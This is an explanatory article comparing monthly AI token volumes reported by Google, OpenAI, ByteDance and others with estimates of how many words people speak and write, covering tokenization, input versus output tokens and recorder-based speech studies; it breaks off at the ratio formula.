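# Monthly AI token volumes compared with all human speech and writing

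## What is being compared, and in what units

Companies that run AI language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, publish figures for how much text their models process. Commentators compare those figures with estimates of how much people say and write. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, made an early comparison in a post on X in February 2024 (ETV Bharat, 2024). He estimated that OpenAI generated about 3 trillion words a month (100 billion a day) and that all people on Earth generated about 3 quadrillion (100 trillion a day). A quadrillion is a thousand trillion, or 10^15.

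One hundred trillion words a day divided among 8 billion people is 12,500 words each, which is close to what researchers have measured for speech alone. OpenAI's output was 0.1% of the human total, or 12.5 words a day per person. Altman gave no source or method for either total, so his post is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

In March 2021 OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) put the output of GPT-3, the company's language model at the time, at an average of 135 billion words a month (4.5 billion a day), or 0.0045% of Altman's human total. The volume rose about 22-fold from then to February 2024, doubling roughly every eight months. The scope also widened, since the 2021 figure covers what GPT-3 generated through OpenAI's API, the interface developers and businesses use to send requests to a model, and by 2024 the company also had ChatGPT. Both figures count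 only what the models generated, while many later figures also include what people fed into them.

### From text to tokens

Later figures also tend to come in tokens rather than words. A token is the unit a model reads and writes, which can be a word, part of a word, or a small piece of an image, sound or video. Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026) describes how AI companies increasingly charge businesses and developers by the token, much as a power company charges by the kilowatt-hour.

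A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens before the model processes it. *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, a guide to OpenAI's own tokenizing software, shows the three-word sentence "tiktoken is great!" becoming six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". The two ordinary words stay whole, each with the space in front of it. The unusual name breaks into three tokens, and the exclamation mark is a separate token.

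Where a tokenizer splits words depends on how engineers build its vocabulary. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, illustrate it with the string "she_shakes_shoes". First "s" and "h" merge, then the space mark joins "sh", then "e" and "s" merge. When engineers run this procedure on a very large body of text until the vocabulary holds 100,000 or 200,000 entries, common words end up whole and rare ones stay in fragments. The mathematician John D. Cook ran an English word list through the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found 6,015 words that took one token, 37,012 that took two and 26,283 that took three (*The difference between tokens and words*, 2025).

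Real sentences need far fewer tokens per word than the two or three that list suggests, because they rely heavily on the few thousand most common words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that a token is about three-quarters of an English word, or about 1.33 tokens per word. Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates 100 tokens with 60 to 80 words, or 1.25 to 1.67 tokens per word. Measurements roughly agree with these figures. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) found 1.3 tokens per word for English web text with the tokenizer of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model. At 1.33 tokens per word, Altman's figures become 4 trillion tokens a month for OpenAI and 4 quadrillion for humanity.

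The rule applies to plain prose, but much of what goes into a model is not plain prose. The GDELT Project, which monitors the world's news media, ran 10,000 English-language television broadcasts through one of Google's Gemini models. Its *Gemini At Scale* reports that the input contained 110.4 million words and came to 416 million tokens, or 3.8 tokens per word. The input also averaged more than ten characters per word, about twice what plain English needs, so much of it cannot have been ordinary prose. Audio and video depart further from the rule. Google counts 32 tokens for each second of audio and 263 for each second of video. A minute of recorded speech at 150 words a minute is therefore 1,920 tokens as audio and about 200 as a transcript. This complicates a comparison with human speech, because the same words can take nearly ten times as many tokens in one form as in the other.

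### Input and output

A request to a model begins with input tokens: the user's question, any attached files, the earlier turns of the conversation, and any instructions from the developer. The model uses these to compute the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The software selects one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the computation again for the next token. The tokens generated this way are output tokens. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper on the physics and economics of AI, treats each run, a "forward pass" through the network, as the physical work required for one token.

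Some output tokens never reach the user. Many current models generate reasoning tokens to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI hides these from the answer but counts and bills them as output, so the count for a two-line reply may include several pages of reasoning.

Most companies report "tokens processed", which counts input and output together. The GDELT run took in 416 million tokens and produced 116 million tokens of visible output and 125 million of reasoning. It could accurately be reported as 657 million tokens processed, 241 million tokens of output, or 116 million tokens that anyone could read. Its output share, meaning output tokens divided by tokens processed, was 37%. The share would be near zero for a job that condensed long documents into single sentences, and near 100% for one that wrote long essays from short prompts.

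People who follow the field closely can confuse tokens generated with tokens processed. The AI newsletter Interconnects (2025) correctly converted Altman's 100 billion words a day into about 4 trillion tokens a month, but then called this about half of Google's 9.7 trillion for April 2024. Altman's figure was for words generated, while Google's was for tokens processed. If OpenAI's models had taken in three tokens for each one they generated, they would have processed about 16 trillion tokens a month, more than Google did.

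### Other languages, other tokenizers

The figure of 1.33 tokens per word is for English, but most people speak other languages. *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) counted tokens per word in Wikipedia text for nine current models and 30 languages. English needed about 1.4 with almost every model. English, Spanish, Portuguese, French, Italian, Dutch and German ranged from 1.4 to 1.9, while Finnish, Hungarian, Greek, Maltese and the Baltic languages needed 2.6 to 3.1.

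Tokens per word is hard to compare across languages, though, because words differ in how much meaning they carry. One Finnish word can express what takes several words in English. Chinese is written without spaces between words, and Thai puts spaces between phrases rather than words, so Gubler counts characters in those languages and warns against comparing the results with English. A better method is to take the same sentence in two languages and divide one token count by the other. Churchill and Skiena used tokenizers of different ages to do this for 997 sentences that professionals had translated into about 200 languages. The table gives the number of tokens each language needs for every English token.

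| Language | GPT-2 and GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (simplified) | 3.19 | 1.89 | 1.26 |
| Vietnamese | 4.60 | 2.47 | 1.50 |
| Hindi | 7.51 | 4.83 | 1.59 |
| Urdu | 6.33 | 4.43 | 1.68 |
| Bengali | 9.70 | 5.89 | 1.72 |

These are languages with hundreds of millions of speakers among them, so they weigh heavily in any world total. The improvement is large. A Hindi text that cost almost five times as many tokens as its English counterpart under GPT-4 costs about 1.6 times as many under GPT-4o, whose vocabulary OpenAI kept for GPT-5. Smaller languages have gained less. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, compared African languages with English on GPT-5's tokenizer and found a median ratio of 1.88, with a maximum of 8.92 for Bambara in the N'Ko script. (Somide's ratio is one of tokens per word, so it runs high for languages with long words.)

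Altman's 3 quadrillion human words a month equal 4 quadrillion tokens at the English rate, 6 quadrillion at two tokens per word and 9 quadrillion at three. Estimates usually apply the English rate to everyone. For example, Thompson (2026), an AI analyst who tracks token volumes, multiplies the words of all 8.3 billion people by 1.33. That would have been badly wrong with the tokenizers of 2019, but with current ones the table suggests that the true human total is perhaps 20 to 50% larger than this method gives, assuming speakers of different languages say about as much as one another. This error is small compared with the gap between tokens processed and output tokens.

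The AI count is also imprecise because a token, unlike a kilowatt-hour, isn't a fixed quantity. Anthropic changed its tokenizer when it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, quotes the company as saying that the same input could produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. For Claude Sonnet 5, released a few months later, Willison quotes Anthropic as giving an increase of approximately 30% over Sonnet 4.6. Hakimov and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 averaged roughly 50% more tokens per word than the median model. A company's reported volume can therefore rise by a third with no increase in text, and a trillion tokens at one company may represent much less text than a trillion at another.

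### Seconds, minutes, days and months

Sources also count over different periods, sometimes within one announcement. In May 2026, Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) gave the company's total as more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, but the traffic through its APIs as roughly 19 billion tokens a minute. That API rate equals 27.4 trillion tokens a day, or 821 trillion in a 30-day month. The second row of the table does the same conversion for a round quadrillion, for comparison with other figures.

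| Volume | Per month (30 days) | Per day | Per minute | Per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's APIs, May 2026 | 821 trillion | 27.4 trillion | 19 billion | 317 million |
| One quadrillion a month | 1 quadrillion | 33.3 trillion | 23.1 billion | 386 million |

A 31-day month adds about 3%, which is well inside the error of everything else here.

### Two questions in one

The monthly total of tokens processed and the estimate of human language are now in roughly the same units, but they measure different activities. Tokens processed include everything a model takes in, much of which people wrote. Commentators' estimates of human language production count what people say and write, but not what they hear, read or silently think. A person who reads a novel therefore adds nothing to the human total, but a model that takes in the same novel adds well over a hundred thousand tokens to the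 AI total, and adds them again when another user uploads it.

The comparison therefore combines two questions. The first is whether AI systems handle more language than people produce. Tokens processed are the right measure for that, and Google's monthly totals are directly relevant. The second is whether AI systems write more than people produce, for which only output tokens count. Altman's 2024 post was about writing. A year and a half later, Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025) reported a prediction, also about writing, that ChatGPT would at some point "say more words a day than all humans say".

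## What the reported token volumes count

Google has published several monthly totals since 2024. At its developer conference in May 2025, Google (2025) reported that its total had grown from 9.7 trillion tokens a year earlier to more than 480 trillion, counted "across our products and APIs". Google (2025) announced more than 980 trillion with its second-quarter earnings that July. In October, the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2025), wrote in *Gemini Enterprise* that Google had reached 1.3 quadrillion "this summer".

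| Month | Tokens processed per month, all Google products | Growth since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 9.7 trillion | |
| May 2025 | 480 trillion | 49-fold |
| June 2025 | 980 trillion | 2-fold |
| Summer 2025 (announced in October) | 1.3 quadrillion | 1.3-fold |
| May 2026 | 3.2 quadrillion | 2.5-fold |

Google also reports a narrower series that covers only what customers send to its own models through its APIs. Google (2025) put this at 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025, and Rijo (2026) collected the quarterly figures since then in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. The monthly column shows these rates converted to tokens per month.

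| Quarter | Google's APIs, per month | Per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 302 trillion | 7 billion |
| Q4 2025 | 432 trillion | 10 billion |
| Q1 2026 | 691 trillion | 16 billion |
| Q2 2026 | 950 trillion | 22 billion |
| Q3 2026 | 1.4 quadrillion | 32 billion |

The APIs accounted for 23% of Google's total in the summer of 2025 and 26% in May 2026, the two times the series can be compared. The rest came from Google's own products, such as Search and the Gemini app, and perhaps from its staff. Google said in May 2026 that AI developer tools inside the company were using more than 90 trillion tokens a month (3 trillion a day), six times the rate in March.

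In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July 2026, Pichai (2026) updated the API figure but not the total. If the APIs still made up a quarter of the total that autumn, Google was processing about 5.5 quadrillion tokens a month. A more recent figure covers a single model. According to EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026), Neon's running total reached 100 trillion on December 4, 16 days after its launch. At that pace, the model would process about 190 trillion tokens a month.

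### Other companies, China and the world

OpenAI's published volumes cover its API but not ChatGPT. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) puts the API at 258 trillion tokens a month (8.6 trillion a day) in October 2025. By April 2026 it was reportedly processing 648 trillion a month (15 billion a minute). Google's APIs processed about as many tokens as OpenAI's in both months. Google's total of 3.2 quadrillion is about five times OpenAI's 648 trillion, but most of that gap arises because Google's figure covers everything it runs, while OpenAI's covers only its API.

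Adding up company totals is also unreliable. Aubakirova and Midha also report that OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to hundreds of models, handles more than 30 trillion tokens a month (1 trillion a day). When OpenRouter forwards a request to an OpenAI model, both companies can count the same tokens.

The available figure for Microsoft is a number of customers. The investor Tunguz notes that the company expected more than 250 customers to process over a trillion tokens each in a year. Together they would process at least 21 trillion tokens a month, and the true volume could be many times larger. Tunguz also mixes up time units in the same post, converting Google's 10 billion tokens a minute into "an annualized run rate of over 430 trillion", when 430 trillion is the volume for one month.

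The technology newsletter Exponential View has estimated the worldwide volume across all providers at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 13 quadrillion a month. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), an article by the research organisation Epoch AI, cites the estimate without naming the quarter. The article appeared in late May 2026, so the latest full quarter the estimate could describe is the first of that year. Google's 3.2 quadrillion would be about 24% of the monthly total.

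The largest reported volumes come from China. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and the chatbot Doubao, reportedly processes 5.4 quadrillion tokens a month (180 trillion a day), more than Google did in May 2026. China's national count reportedly rose from 4.2 quadrillion a month (140 trillion a day) in March 2026 to 15 quadrillion (500 trillion a day) in June.

China's reported rise from 140 to 500 trillion tokens a day would be a 3.6-fold increase in three months, which is hard to explain by growth alone. Epoch AI puts the growth of Exponential View's world total at around tenfold a year, or 1.8-fold in three months. At that pace China would have reached about 250 trillion tokens a day in June, half the reported number. Google's API traffic grew by 38% between the first and second quarters. The June count for China is also larger than Exponential View's estimate for the whole world a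 few months earlier. A wider scope, such as one that included more providers or companies' internal use, would explain the discrepancy and probably accounts for part of the jump, but the two totals alone aren't enough to work out how much. Until a count with a constant definition is available, it is safer not to treat the rise as a growth rate.

ByteDance's reported volume is larger than the March count for the whole country, so either the ByteDance figure is from a later date or the two counts cover different things.

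### Why the counts are larger than the text

The most important reason is that chatbot software sends the model the whole conversation again with each new message, because the model keeps no memory of its own between requests. Suppose a conversation has ten turns, and in each the user writes 200 tokens and the model replies with 300. The input is 200 tokens in the first turn, 700 in the second (the first exchange plus the new message) and 4,700 in the tenth. Over the ten turns, the model takes in 24,500 tokens and generates 3,000, so output is 11% of the total. The company can report 27,500 tokens processed, although the user and the model wrote only 5,000 between them.

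The gap widens as the conversation gets longer. With *n* turns of equal size, the tokens processed are (*n* + 1)/2 times the distinct text, which is 5.5 times for ten turns and about 50 times for a hundred. At a hundred turns, the output share has fallen to 1.2%.

A hundred turns would be long for a chat but is not unusual for an agent. An agent is a system in which a model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as file search or a web browser. After each step, the software adds the tool's result to the context and sends the whole context back to the model. Epoch AI cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. That is about 700 million tokens per employee (24 million a day), far more than anyone could read or write. Most of these tokens must be material that software passed to models, much of it repeatedly.

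Providers avoid repeating some computation by caching, or storing, the results for text the model has already seen. They still bill cached tokens as input, but at a lower price. In one price calculation for coding, Epoch AI assumes 80% of input tokens come from the cache. Google didn't specify in its May 2026 announcement whether its total of 3.2 quadrillion tokens includes cached ones, which could make a large difference.

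Long documents have a similar effect. If a thousand people each ask about the same 100,000-token report and get a 200-token answer, the count rises by about 100 million tokens, but only 200,000 of them are answers.

Some of the volume comes from people who never chose to use a language model. Google places automatic summaries, called AI Overviews, above many search results, and in May 2026 they had more than 2.5 billion monthly users. Epoch AI thinks these summaries probably make Google the world's largest producer of tokens, but they may not explain most of Google's total. Excluding API traffic, that total is about 2.4 quadrillion tokens a month, or 950,000 for each AI Overviews user (32,000 a day). If each summary took 5,000 tokens, including the web pages the model read, users would have to see an average of more than six a day to account for all these tokens. So either the summaries use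 much more input than that, or a large part of the total comes from elsewhere in Google's products.

Video may account for some of the tokens. At Google's rate of 263 tokens a second, an hour of video is about 950,000 tokens, while a transcript of an hour of continuous speech is about 12,000. Ask YouTube, a feature that answers questions about videos, had more than 140 million users in June 2026. If each had asked one question about a ten-minute video, and the model had processed the images rather than a transcript, that would have added 22 trillion tokens to the month's total. Models can also output images and video. By May 2026 people had made more than 50 billion images with Google's Nano Banana models, and any tokens those images used are not language. Google doesn't report image, audio and video tokens separately, so nobody outside the company can subtract them from the total.

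Reasoning tokens also add to the total, but they raise the output share, whereas resent history and long documents lower it. *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, cites an analysis in which Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model, used about 17 times as many tokens per request as the previous version.

### How much of the total is output

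The companies' headline totals don't separate input from output, so commentators have to assume an output share. Thompson assumes three input tokens for every output token, which makes output 25% of the total. Epoch AI assumes token counts for three kinds of request: general use with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, agents with 25,000 in and 1,000 out, and long agent sessions with 128,000 in and 1,000 out. It chose the first partly because engineers often use that size to test chips.

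Measured traffic is available from OpenRouter. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, analysed the records of billions of requests, more than 100 trillion tokens in all. They could not see the text, but each record held the number of tokens in and out, with reasoning counted as output. By late 2025 the average request had just over 6,000 input tokens and about 400 output tokens, an output share of 6%. (Epoch AI cites the same study for an average output of around 800 tokens, which would double the share to 12%. Aubakirova and colleagues give 400 in their text.)

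The table applies each ratio to Google's total for May 2026.

| Basis | Input tokens per output token | Output share | Google's implied output per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's assumption | 3 | 25% | 800 trillion |
| Epoch AI, general use | 8 | 11% | 356 trillion |
| OpenRouter average, late 2025 | 15 | 6% | 200 trillion |
| Epoch AI, agents | 25 | 4% | 123 trillion |
| Epoch AI, long agent sessions | 128 | 0.8% | 25 trillion |

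The highest implied output is 32 times the lowest, or about six times without the long agent sessions. This is by far the largest uncertainty in the AI total.

OpenRouter's average is the best evidence here because it comes from real traffic, but OpenRouter's users, mostly developers and the customers of their apps, aren't typical of everyone who uses AI. Its volume is also only about 1% of Google's. Programming made up about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 and more than half by the end of the study, and coding requests often had more than 20,000 input tokens. Ordinary chatbot use, with short questions and fairly long answers, probably has a higher output share. The GDELT Project's run of television broadcasts, with an output share of 37%, shows how far a single job can be from the average.

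The direction of change in the output share is clearer than its size. Aubakirova and colleagues found that the average input had grown about fourfold from 1,500 tokens, while the average output had not quite tripled from 150. The output share therefore fell from about 9% to 6%, even though reasoning tokens were making outputs longer. If other providers' traffic has changed in the same way as agents have spread, total tokens processed have grown faster than output tokens, and assuming a fixed ratio of output to total tokens will overstate the growth in output.

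### Computing effort or use

Pichai has presented the totals as a sign of how widely people use AI, and described tokens as "many representing a problem being solved". But when Google announced 1.3 quadrillion tokens, The Decoder argued that the number mostly measures computing effort, because reasoning models do far more work on each request and even a greeting can set off dozens of steps. If so, the total could rise steeply without people using AI more.

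The criticism fits the first year of Google's series fairly well. Between April 2024 and May 2025 the total grew about 50-fold, while the number of developers who built with Gemini grew fivefold. If every request had become 17 times as long, as in the analysis The Decoder cites, tripling the number of requests would have produced the rest of the growth. Not all of Google's traffic moved to reasoning models, so the number of requests must have more than tripled, but longer requests could easily have been the larger factor.

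It fits the following year less well. From May 2025 to May 2026, Google's total grew 6.7-fold. Google reports that over the same period, the Gemini app's monthly users rose from 400 million to more than 900 million and its daily requests grew more than sevenfold. Requests in this one product therefore grew at least as fast as tokens did across the company, and the average user made about three times as many requests as a year earlier. Google doesn't publish the app's token count, so requests there may also have become longer.

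Customers are also paying for much of the API traffic. The number of Google Cloud customers that had processed more than a trillion tokens in the previous 12 months rose from over 375 in May 2026 to nearly 500 in July. Kanchwala reports in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* that Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to $30.7 billion. API tokens grew 4.6-fold over that year. The two rates aren't directly comparable, since the cloud business also sells storage and rents out computers, but businesses are clearly finding uses they will pay for. Token counts still aren't a good measure of value because, as EconoTimes points out, the price depends on whether the tokens are sent or generated and how many come from the cache.

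The same differences make the totals a poor measure of computing effort, and The Decoder's argument goes too far on this point. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025), a study of agents that use outside tools, reports that output tokens usually cost four to eight times as much as input tokens. This is partly because models process input tokens in parallel but generate output tokens one after another. Cached tokens need even less computing than other input tokens, and a small model needs far less than a large one for the same text. Google could double its token count by having a small model reread cached documents, while its computing load rose by much less than 50%.

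## How much language people produce

Most estimates of the human total start from recordings of about 2,600 people. Psychologists asked them to wear a small device, the Electronically Activated Recorder, which switched on for short periods through the day, often for 30 seconds every 12 minutes. The wearers didn't know when it was recording. Research assistants transcribed only what the wearer said, and software counted the words.

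*Are women really (not) more talkative than men?* (Tidwell, Danvers and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how researchers turn these fragments into a daily figure. If the recorder catches 3,200 words in 400 30-second clips, the average is 8 words per clip, or 960 words an hour and 16,320 over a 17-hour waking day. The researchers assume every adult is awake for 17 hours, so the estimate is about 6% too high for someone who sleeps eight hours.

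The psychologist Matthias Mehl and colleagues published the first figures of this kind in 2007, a year after a popular book claimed that women speak about 20,000 words a day and men about 7,000. Their 396 participants averaged 15,959 words a day, with little difference between women (16,215) and men (15,669). Many estimates of human language still use the overall average, rounded to 16,000. However, all the participants were students, and 87% of the data came from Austin, Texas.

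Tidwell's team, which included Mehl, repeated the study with 2,197 new participants aged 10 to 94, pooling 631,030 recordings from 22 samples. The average fell to 12,792 words a day, or about 85 minutes of continuous speech at 150 words a minute. Women averaged 13,349 words and men 11,950. Individual estimates ranged from 62 to 124,134, but the extremes are probably inaccurate because the average participant provided less than three hours of audio. Reaching 124,134 would require speaking 122 words a minute for all 17 waking hours. Random errors in individual estimates largely cancel out in an average over thousands of people.

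### From 2,197 people to 8.3 billion

If all 8.3 billion people spoke 12,700 words a day, they would produce 3.2 quadrillion words a month (105 trillion a day), close to Altman's estimate. At 1.33 tokens per word, that is 4.2 quadrillion tokens a month. The average would be accurate to within about 400 words if the 2,197 participants were a random sample of humanity, but 86% of them lived in the United States and the rest in Switzerland, Serbia and Australia. Those four countries have about 5% of the world's people. The participants had joined studies on other subjects, such as divorce, breast cancer and meditation, and seldom wore the recorder at work.

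The samples also included nobody under 10. The blog Educating Silicon allows for young children by assuming that 90% of people are old enough to speak, which would reduce 4.2 quadrillion tokens to 3.8 quadrillion. But the samples underrepresented working-age adults, who talk the most. The table combines men and women in each age group and compares the sample with approximate shares of the world population.

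| Age | Average words per day | Share of sample | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | Not measured | 0% | 16% |
| 10–17 | 8,900 | 9% | 13% |
| 18–24 | 12,200 | 36% | 11% |
| 25–64 | 16,900 | 31% | 50% |
| 65 and over | 9,500 | 23% | 10% |

If children under 10 speak half as much as adolescents, weighting these averages by world population gives about 12,600 words a day. This is almost the same as the unweighted figure because the effects of the missing children and missing working-age adults roughly cancel out. The total would be 3.9 quadrillion tokens a month if the children said nothing, and 4.4 quadrillion if they spoke as much as adolescents.

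*Everyday language input and production in 1,001 children from six continents* (Bergelson et al., 2023) analysed more than 2,500 day-long recordings of children aged 2 to 48 months in 12 countries, but it counted vocalizations rather than words, so its data are not in the right form for this estimate. For adults aged 25 to 64, *Do women talk more than men?* (Blue, 2025), an article from Mehl's university, gives averages of 21,845 words a day for women and 18,570 for men. Those averages come from a statistical model; the raw averages were 17,710 and 15,641. With the model's figures, the total would be about 4.7 quadrillion.

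Culture could matter more than age. The total would be 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month if people outside the four countries spoke 25% less than the participants, and 5.2 quadrillion if they spoke 25% more. These percentages are illustrative, because no comparable recordings cover most of the world. Questionnaires would be a poor substitute for recordings. Among the participants who rated their own talkativeness, the correlation between ratings and recorded word counts was only 0.22. *Assessing language background and experiences among heritage bilinguals* also describes a comparison of Mexicans and Americans in which the validity of self-reports differed between the two cultures.

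### Are people speaking less?

The recordings end in 2019, and people may talk less now. Pfeifer and Mehl (2026), in *Sliding Into Silence?*, found that average daily speech fell by about 338 words a year from 2005 to 2019. Mehl told Rajalakshmi (2026), in *Are we talking less?*, that the annual decline was 452 words for people under 25 and 314 for those 25 and older.

The trend line that Tidwell and colleagues fitted falls from 16,632 words a day in 2005 to about 11,900 in 2019. This matches the total fall of about 28% reported in *New paper*, an announcement from Pfeifer's Language and Cognition Lab at the University of Missouri–Kansas City (UMKC). Mehl describes a smaller fall, from around 16,000 words to around 12,700, but 12,700 is roughly the average for the whole period. If the trend has continued, people now speak about 9,500 words a day, and the world total for speech is 3.2 quadrillion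 tokens a month.

There are good reasons to doubt that extrapolation. The 95% interval for the yearly decline runs from 25 to 652 words, so the fall over 21 years could be anywhere from about 500 to almost 14,000 words. The mix of participants also changed: 410 of the 508 people aged 65 or over came from two samples recorded between 2015 and 2017, and older people speak much less than those of working age. Tidwell and colleagues' trend model included gender but not age, so some of the apparent decline may come from most older participants being recorded later. Splitting the sample at age 25 doesn't fully solve this, because retired people and working-age adults remain in the same group.

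### How much people write

Thompson's estimate of the human total assumes that each person produces 16,000 words a day, 13,000 spoken and 3,000 written. Thompson gives no source for the 3,000, but it can be checked against figures on messages and email.

Educating Silicon estimates that instant messages and email contain 33 trillion words a month (1.1 trillion a day), or about 130 words a day per person. It starts from about 200 billion instant messages a day across the largest apps and halves this, assuming that companies count a group message once for each recipient. At an average of 5.85 words, the remaining 100 billion messages contain about 0.6 trillion words. Removing spam and duplicates sent to several people reduces the 350 billion emails a day to 11 billion, which at about 50 words each add another 0.5 trillion. Public posts would add little, since even three billion Facebook users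 each writing 0.9 posts a day, at 17.5 words per post, would add only about 6 words a day per person.

These inputs are rough, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 20 to reach 3,000. Meta (2026) reported that WhatsApp traffic hit a record 30 million messages a second during the World Cup final. Keeping up that rate all day would give an upper limit of 2.6 trillion messages, or about 1,800 words per person at the same average length. The normal rate is far lower. NDTV reported in 2020 that WhatsApp was delivering roughly 100 billion messages a day, or about 1.2 million a second. Typing speed makes 3,000 words look equally unlikely, since at 40 words a minute everyone in the world, including infants, would have to type for 75 minutes a day.

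The message and email figures leave out schoolwork, handwriting, office documents and computer code. If a billion people each wrote 1,000 words of such material a day, that would add 120 words per person worldwide. Counting all 200 billion messages, raising their average length to ten words and doubling the email volume would bring the total to about 480. A reasonable central estimate is therefore 300 written words per person a day, and a generous one is 500. Thompson's 3,000 is much too high as a world average, though it might suit an office worker who writes all day.

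If speech really fell by about 4,700 words a day between 2005 and 2019, as the trend implies, writing probably replaced only a minority of the lost words. Participants in rich countries surely type more than the world average, but even ten times that average for messages and email would be only 1,300 words a day. Mehl, however, told Rajalakshmi that typed words may have made up for the lost spoken ones, and that people's total output may even have grown.

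### The monthly total

Adding 300 written words to 12,700 spoken words gives 13,000 words per person per day. For 8.3 billion people, that is 3.2 quadrillion words, or 4.3 quadrillion tokens, a month. Writing accounts for only about 0.1 quadrillion of those tokens, so almost all the uncertainty comes from speech.

The low estimate assumes that the decline in speech continued to 2026 and adds 100 written words. The high estimate uses a total of 16,000 words, which could be Thompson's combined figure or the 2007 speech average with no writing.

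| Estimate | Words per person per day | Words per month | Tokens per month | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,600 | 2.4 quadrillion | 3.2 quadrillion | 106 trillion |
| Central | 13,000 | 3.2 quadrillion | 4.3 quadrillion | 144 trillion |
| High | 16,000 | 4.0 quadrillion | 5.3 quadrillion | 177 trillion |

The true value could lie outside this range. If the decline continued and people in other cultures spoke 25% less than the participants, the total would be about 2.4 quadrillion tokens. Allowing for the extra tokens that other languages need would raise the central value to between 5.2 and 6.5 quadrillion. Thompson's page also gives a second, higher total of 6.4 quadrillion tokens a month (213 trillion a day), based on 20,000 words per person. None of the three speech studies found an average that high, and people write too little to make up the difference.

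### What people hear, read and silently think

People take in far more language than they produce. *Measuring Consumer Information*, by Bohn and Short, estimated that 100,500 words a day reached the average American in 2008, nearly eight times what Tidwell's participants spoke. Bohn and Short multiplied the time people spent with each medium by the words it delivers per minute. Television supplied 45% of the words and the internet 25%.

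Their definition includes a television playing in the background, even if nobody is paying attention, and counts a programme once for each viewer. It leaves out media at work and all face-to-face conversation. Educating Silicon extends data on young children to later life and suggests that people hear about 5 million words a year, or 13,700 a day. That is close to the average number of words people speak, as one would expect if most conversations are between two people.

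If everyone took in as many words from media as an American did in 2008, the world's intake would be about 33 quadrillion tokens a month. At Educating Silicon's rate for words heard, it would be 4.5 quadrillion. Actual intake is probably between the two, or above both if conversation is added to heavy media use. This range matters because the closest human equivalent of tokens processed is production plus intake.

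Inner speech is even harder to measure, because a worn recorder can't capture it and people are poor judges of how much they say even aloud. No usable count of silent words exists, but the number could be large. At the pace of ordinary speech, each hour a day spent thinking in words would add 9,000 words a day per person, or about 3 quadrillion tokens a month worldwide. AI output usually includes reasoning tokens, so a comparison that leaves out inner speech counts hidden reasoning for AI but not for people.

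## Whether AI now produces more language than people

Altman returned to the comparison in December 2025, nearly two years after his post on X. In the interview *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win* (Kantrowitz, 2025), he supposed that a leading AI company might be generating about 300 trillion tokens a month (10 trillion a day) and that the average person outputs 20,000 tokens a day, though he expected the second number to be wrong. At that rate, 8 billion people would produce 4.8 quadrillion tokens a month, and the company's output would be about 6% of that. Altman predicted that a single company's models would eventually output more than all of humanity, then 10 times as much, then 100 times. He gave no date, but if the company's output grew tenfold a year, it would pass the human total in early 2027.

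In February 2026, Thompson forecast that the combined output of all AI models would pass 5.3 quadrillion tokens a month (176 trillion a day) by June 2026, and that a single company would pass that level by January 2027. Thompson started from a world output of about 1.8 quadrillion tokens a month (60 trillion a day) at the end of 2025 and multiplied every company's output by ten each year. At that rate, world output would take between five and six months to grow the required 2.9-fold. ByteDance, which Thompson ranks as the largest producer at 473 trillion tokens a month (15.75 trillion a day), would take just over a year to grow the required 11-fold.

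Thompson (2026), in *Output per frontier AI model*, used a higher human total of 6.4 quadrillion tokens a month (213 trillion a day), based on 20,000 words a day for each of 8 billion people. Thompson quotes Altman's interview, so the 20,000 may be Altman's token figure mistakenly treated as words, which would inflate the total by a third. At tenfold growth, the higher total would delay both forecast dates by only about a month.

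The starting volume matters more. Thompson estimates that Chinese companies were generating 870 trillion tokens a month (29 trillion a day) at the end of 2025. If output is 25% of all tokens processed, as assumed, they were processing 3.5 quadrillion a month. CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026) gives an official count of 3 quadrillion a month (100 trillion a day) for the same time, so the Chinese volume is about right. The 25% share has weaker support. Thompson defends it by treating Altman's figure of 300 trillion generated tokens as the output portion of Google's 1.3 quadrillion processed tokens, but Altman was not talking about Google.

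The investment research firm 3Fourteen Research estimates that AI systems generate "tens of trillions of tokens per day", according to *AI Is About to Speak More Than Humans* (2026), a blog post by Runloop, which sells infrastructure for AI agents. That could mean anything from 0.3 to 3 quadrillion tokens a month, or 6% to 57% of Thompson's 5.3 quadrillion. Runloop therefore expects AI to overtake people soon.

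### The ratio

One formula covers all these claims:

*AI output ÷ human production = (tokens processed × output share) ÷ (people × words per person × tokens per word)*

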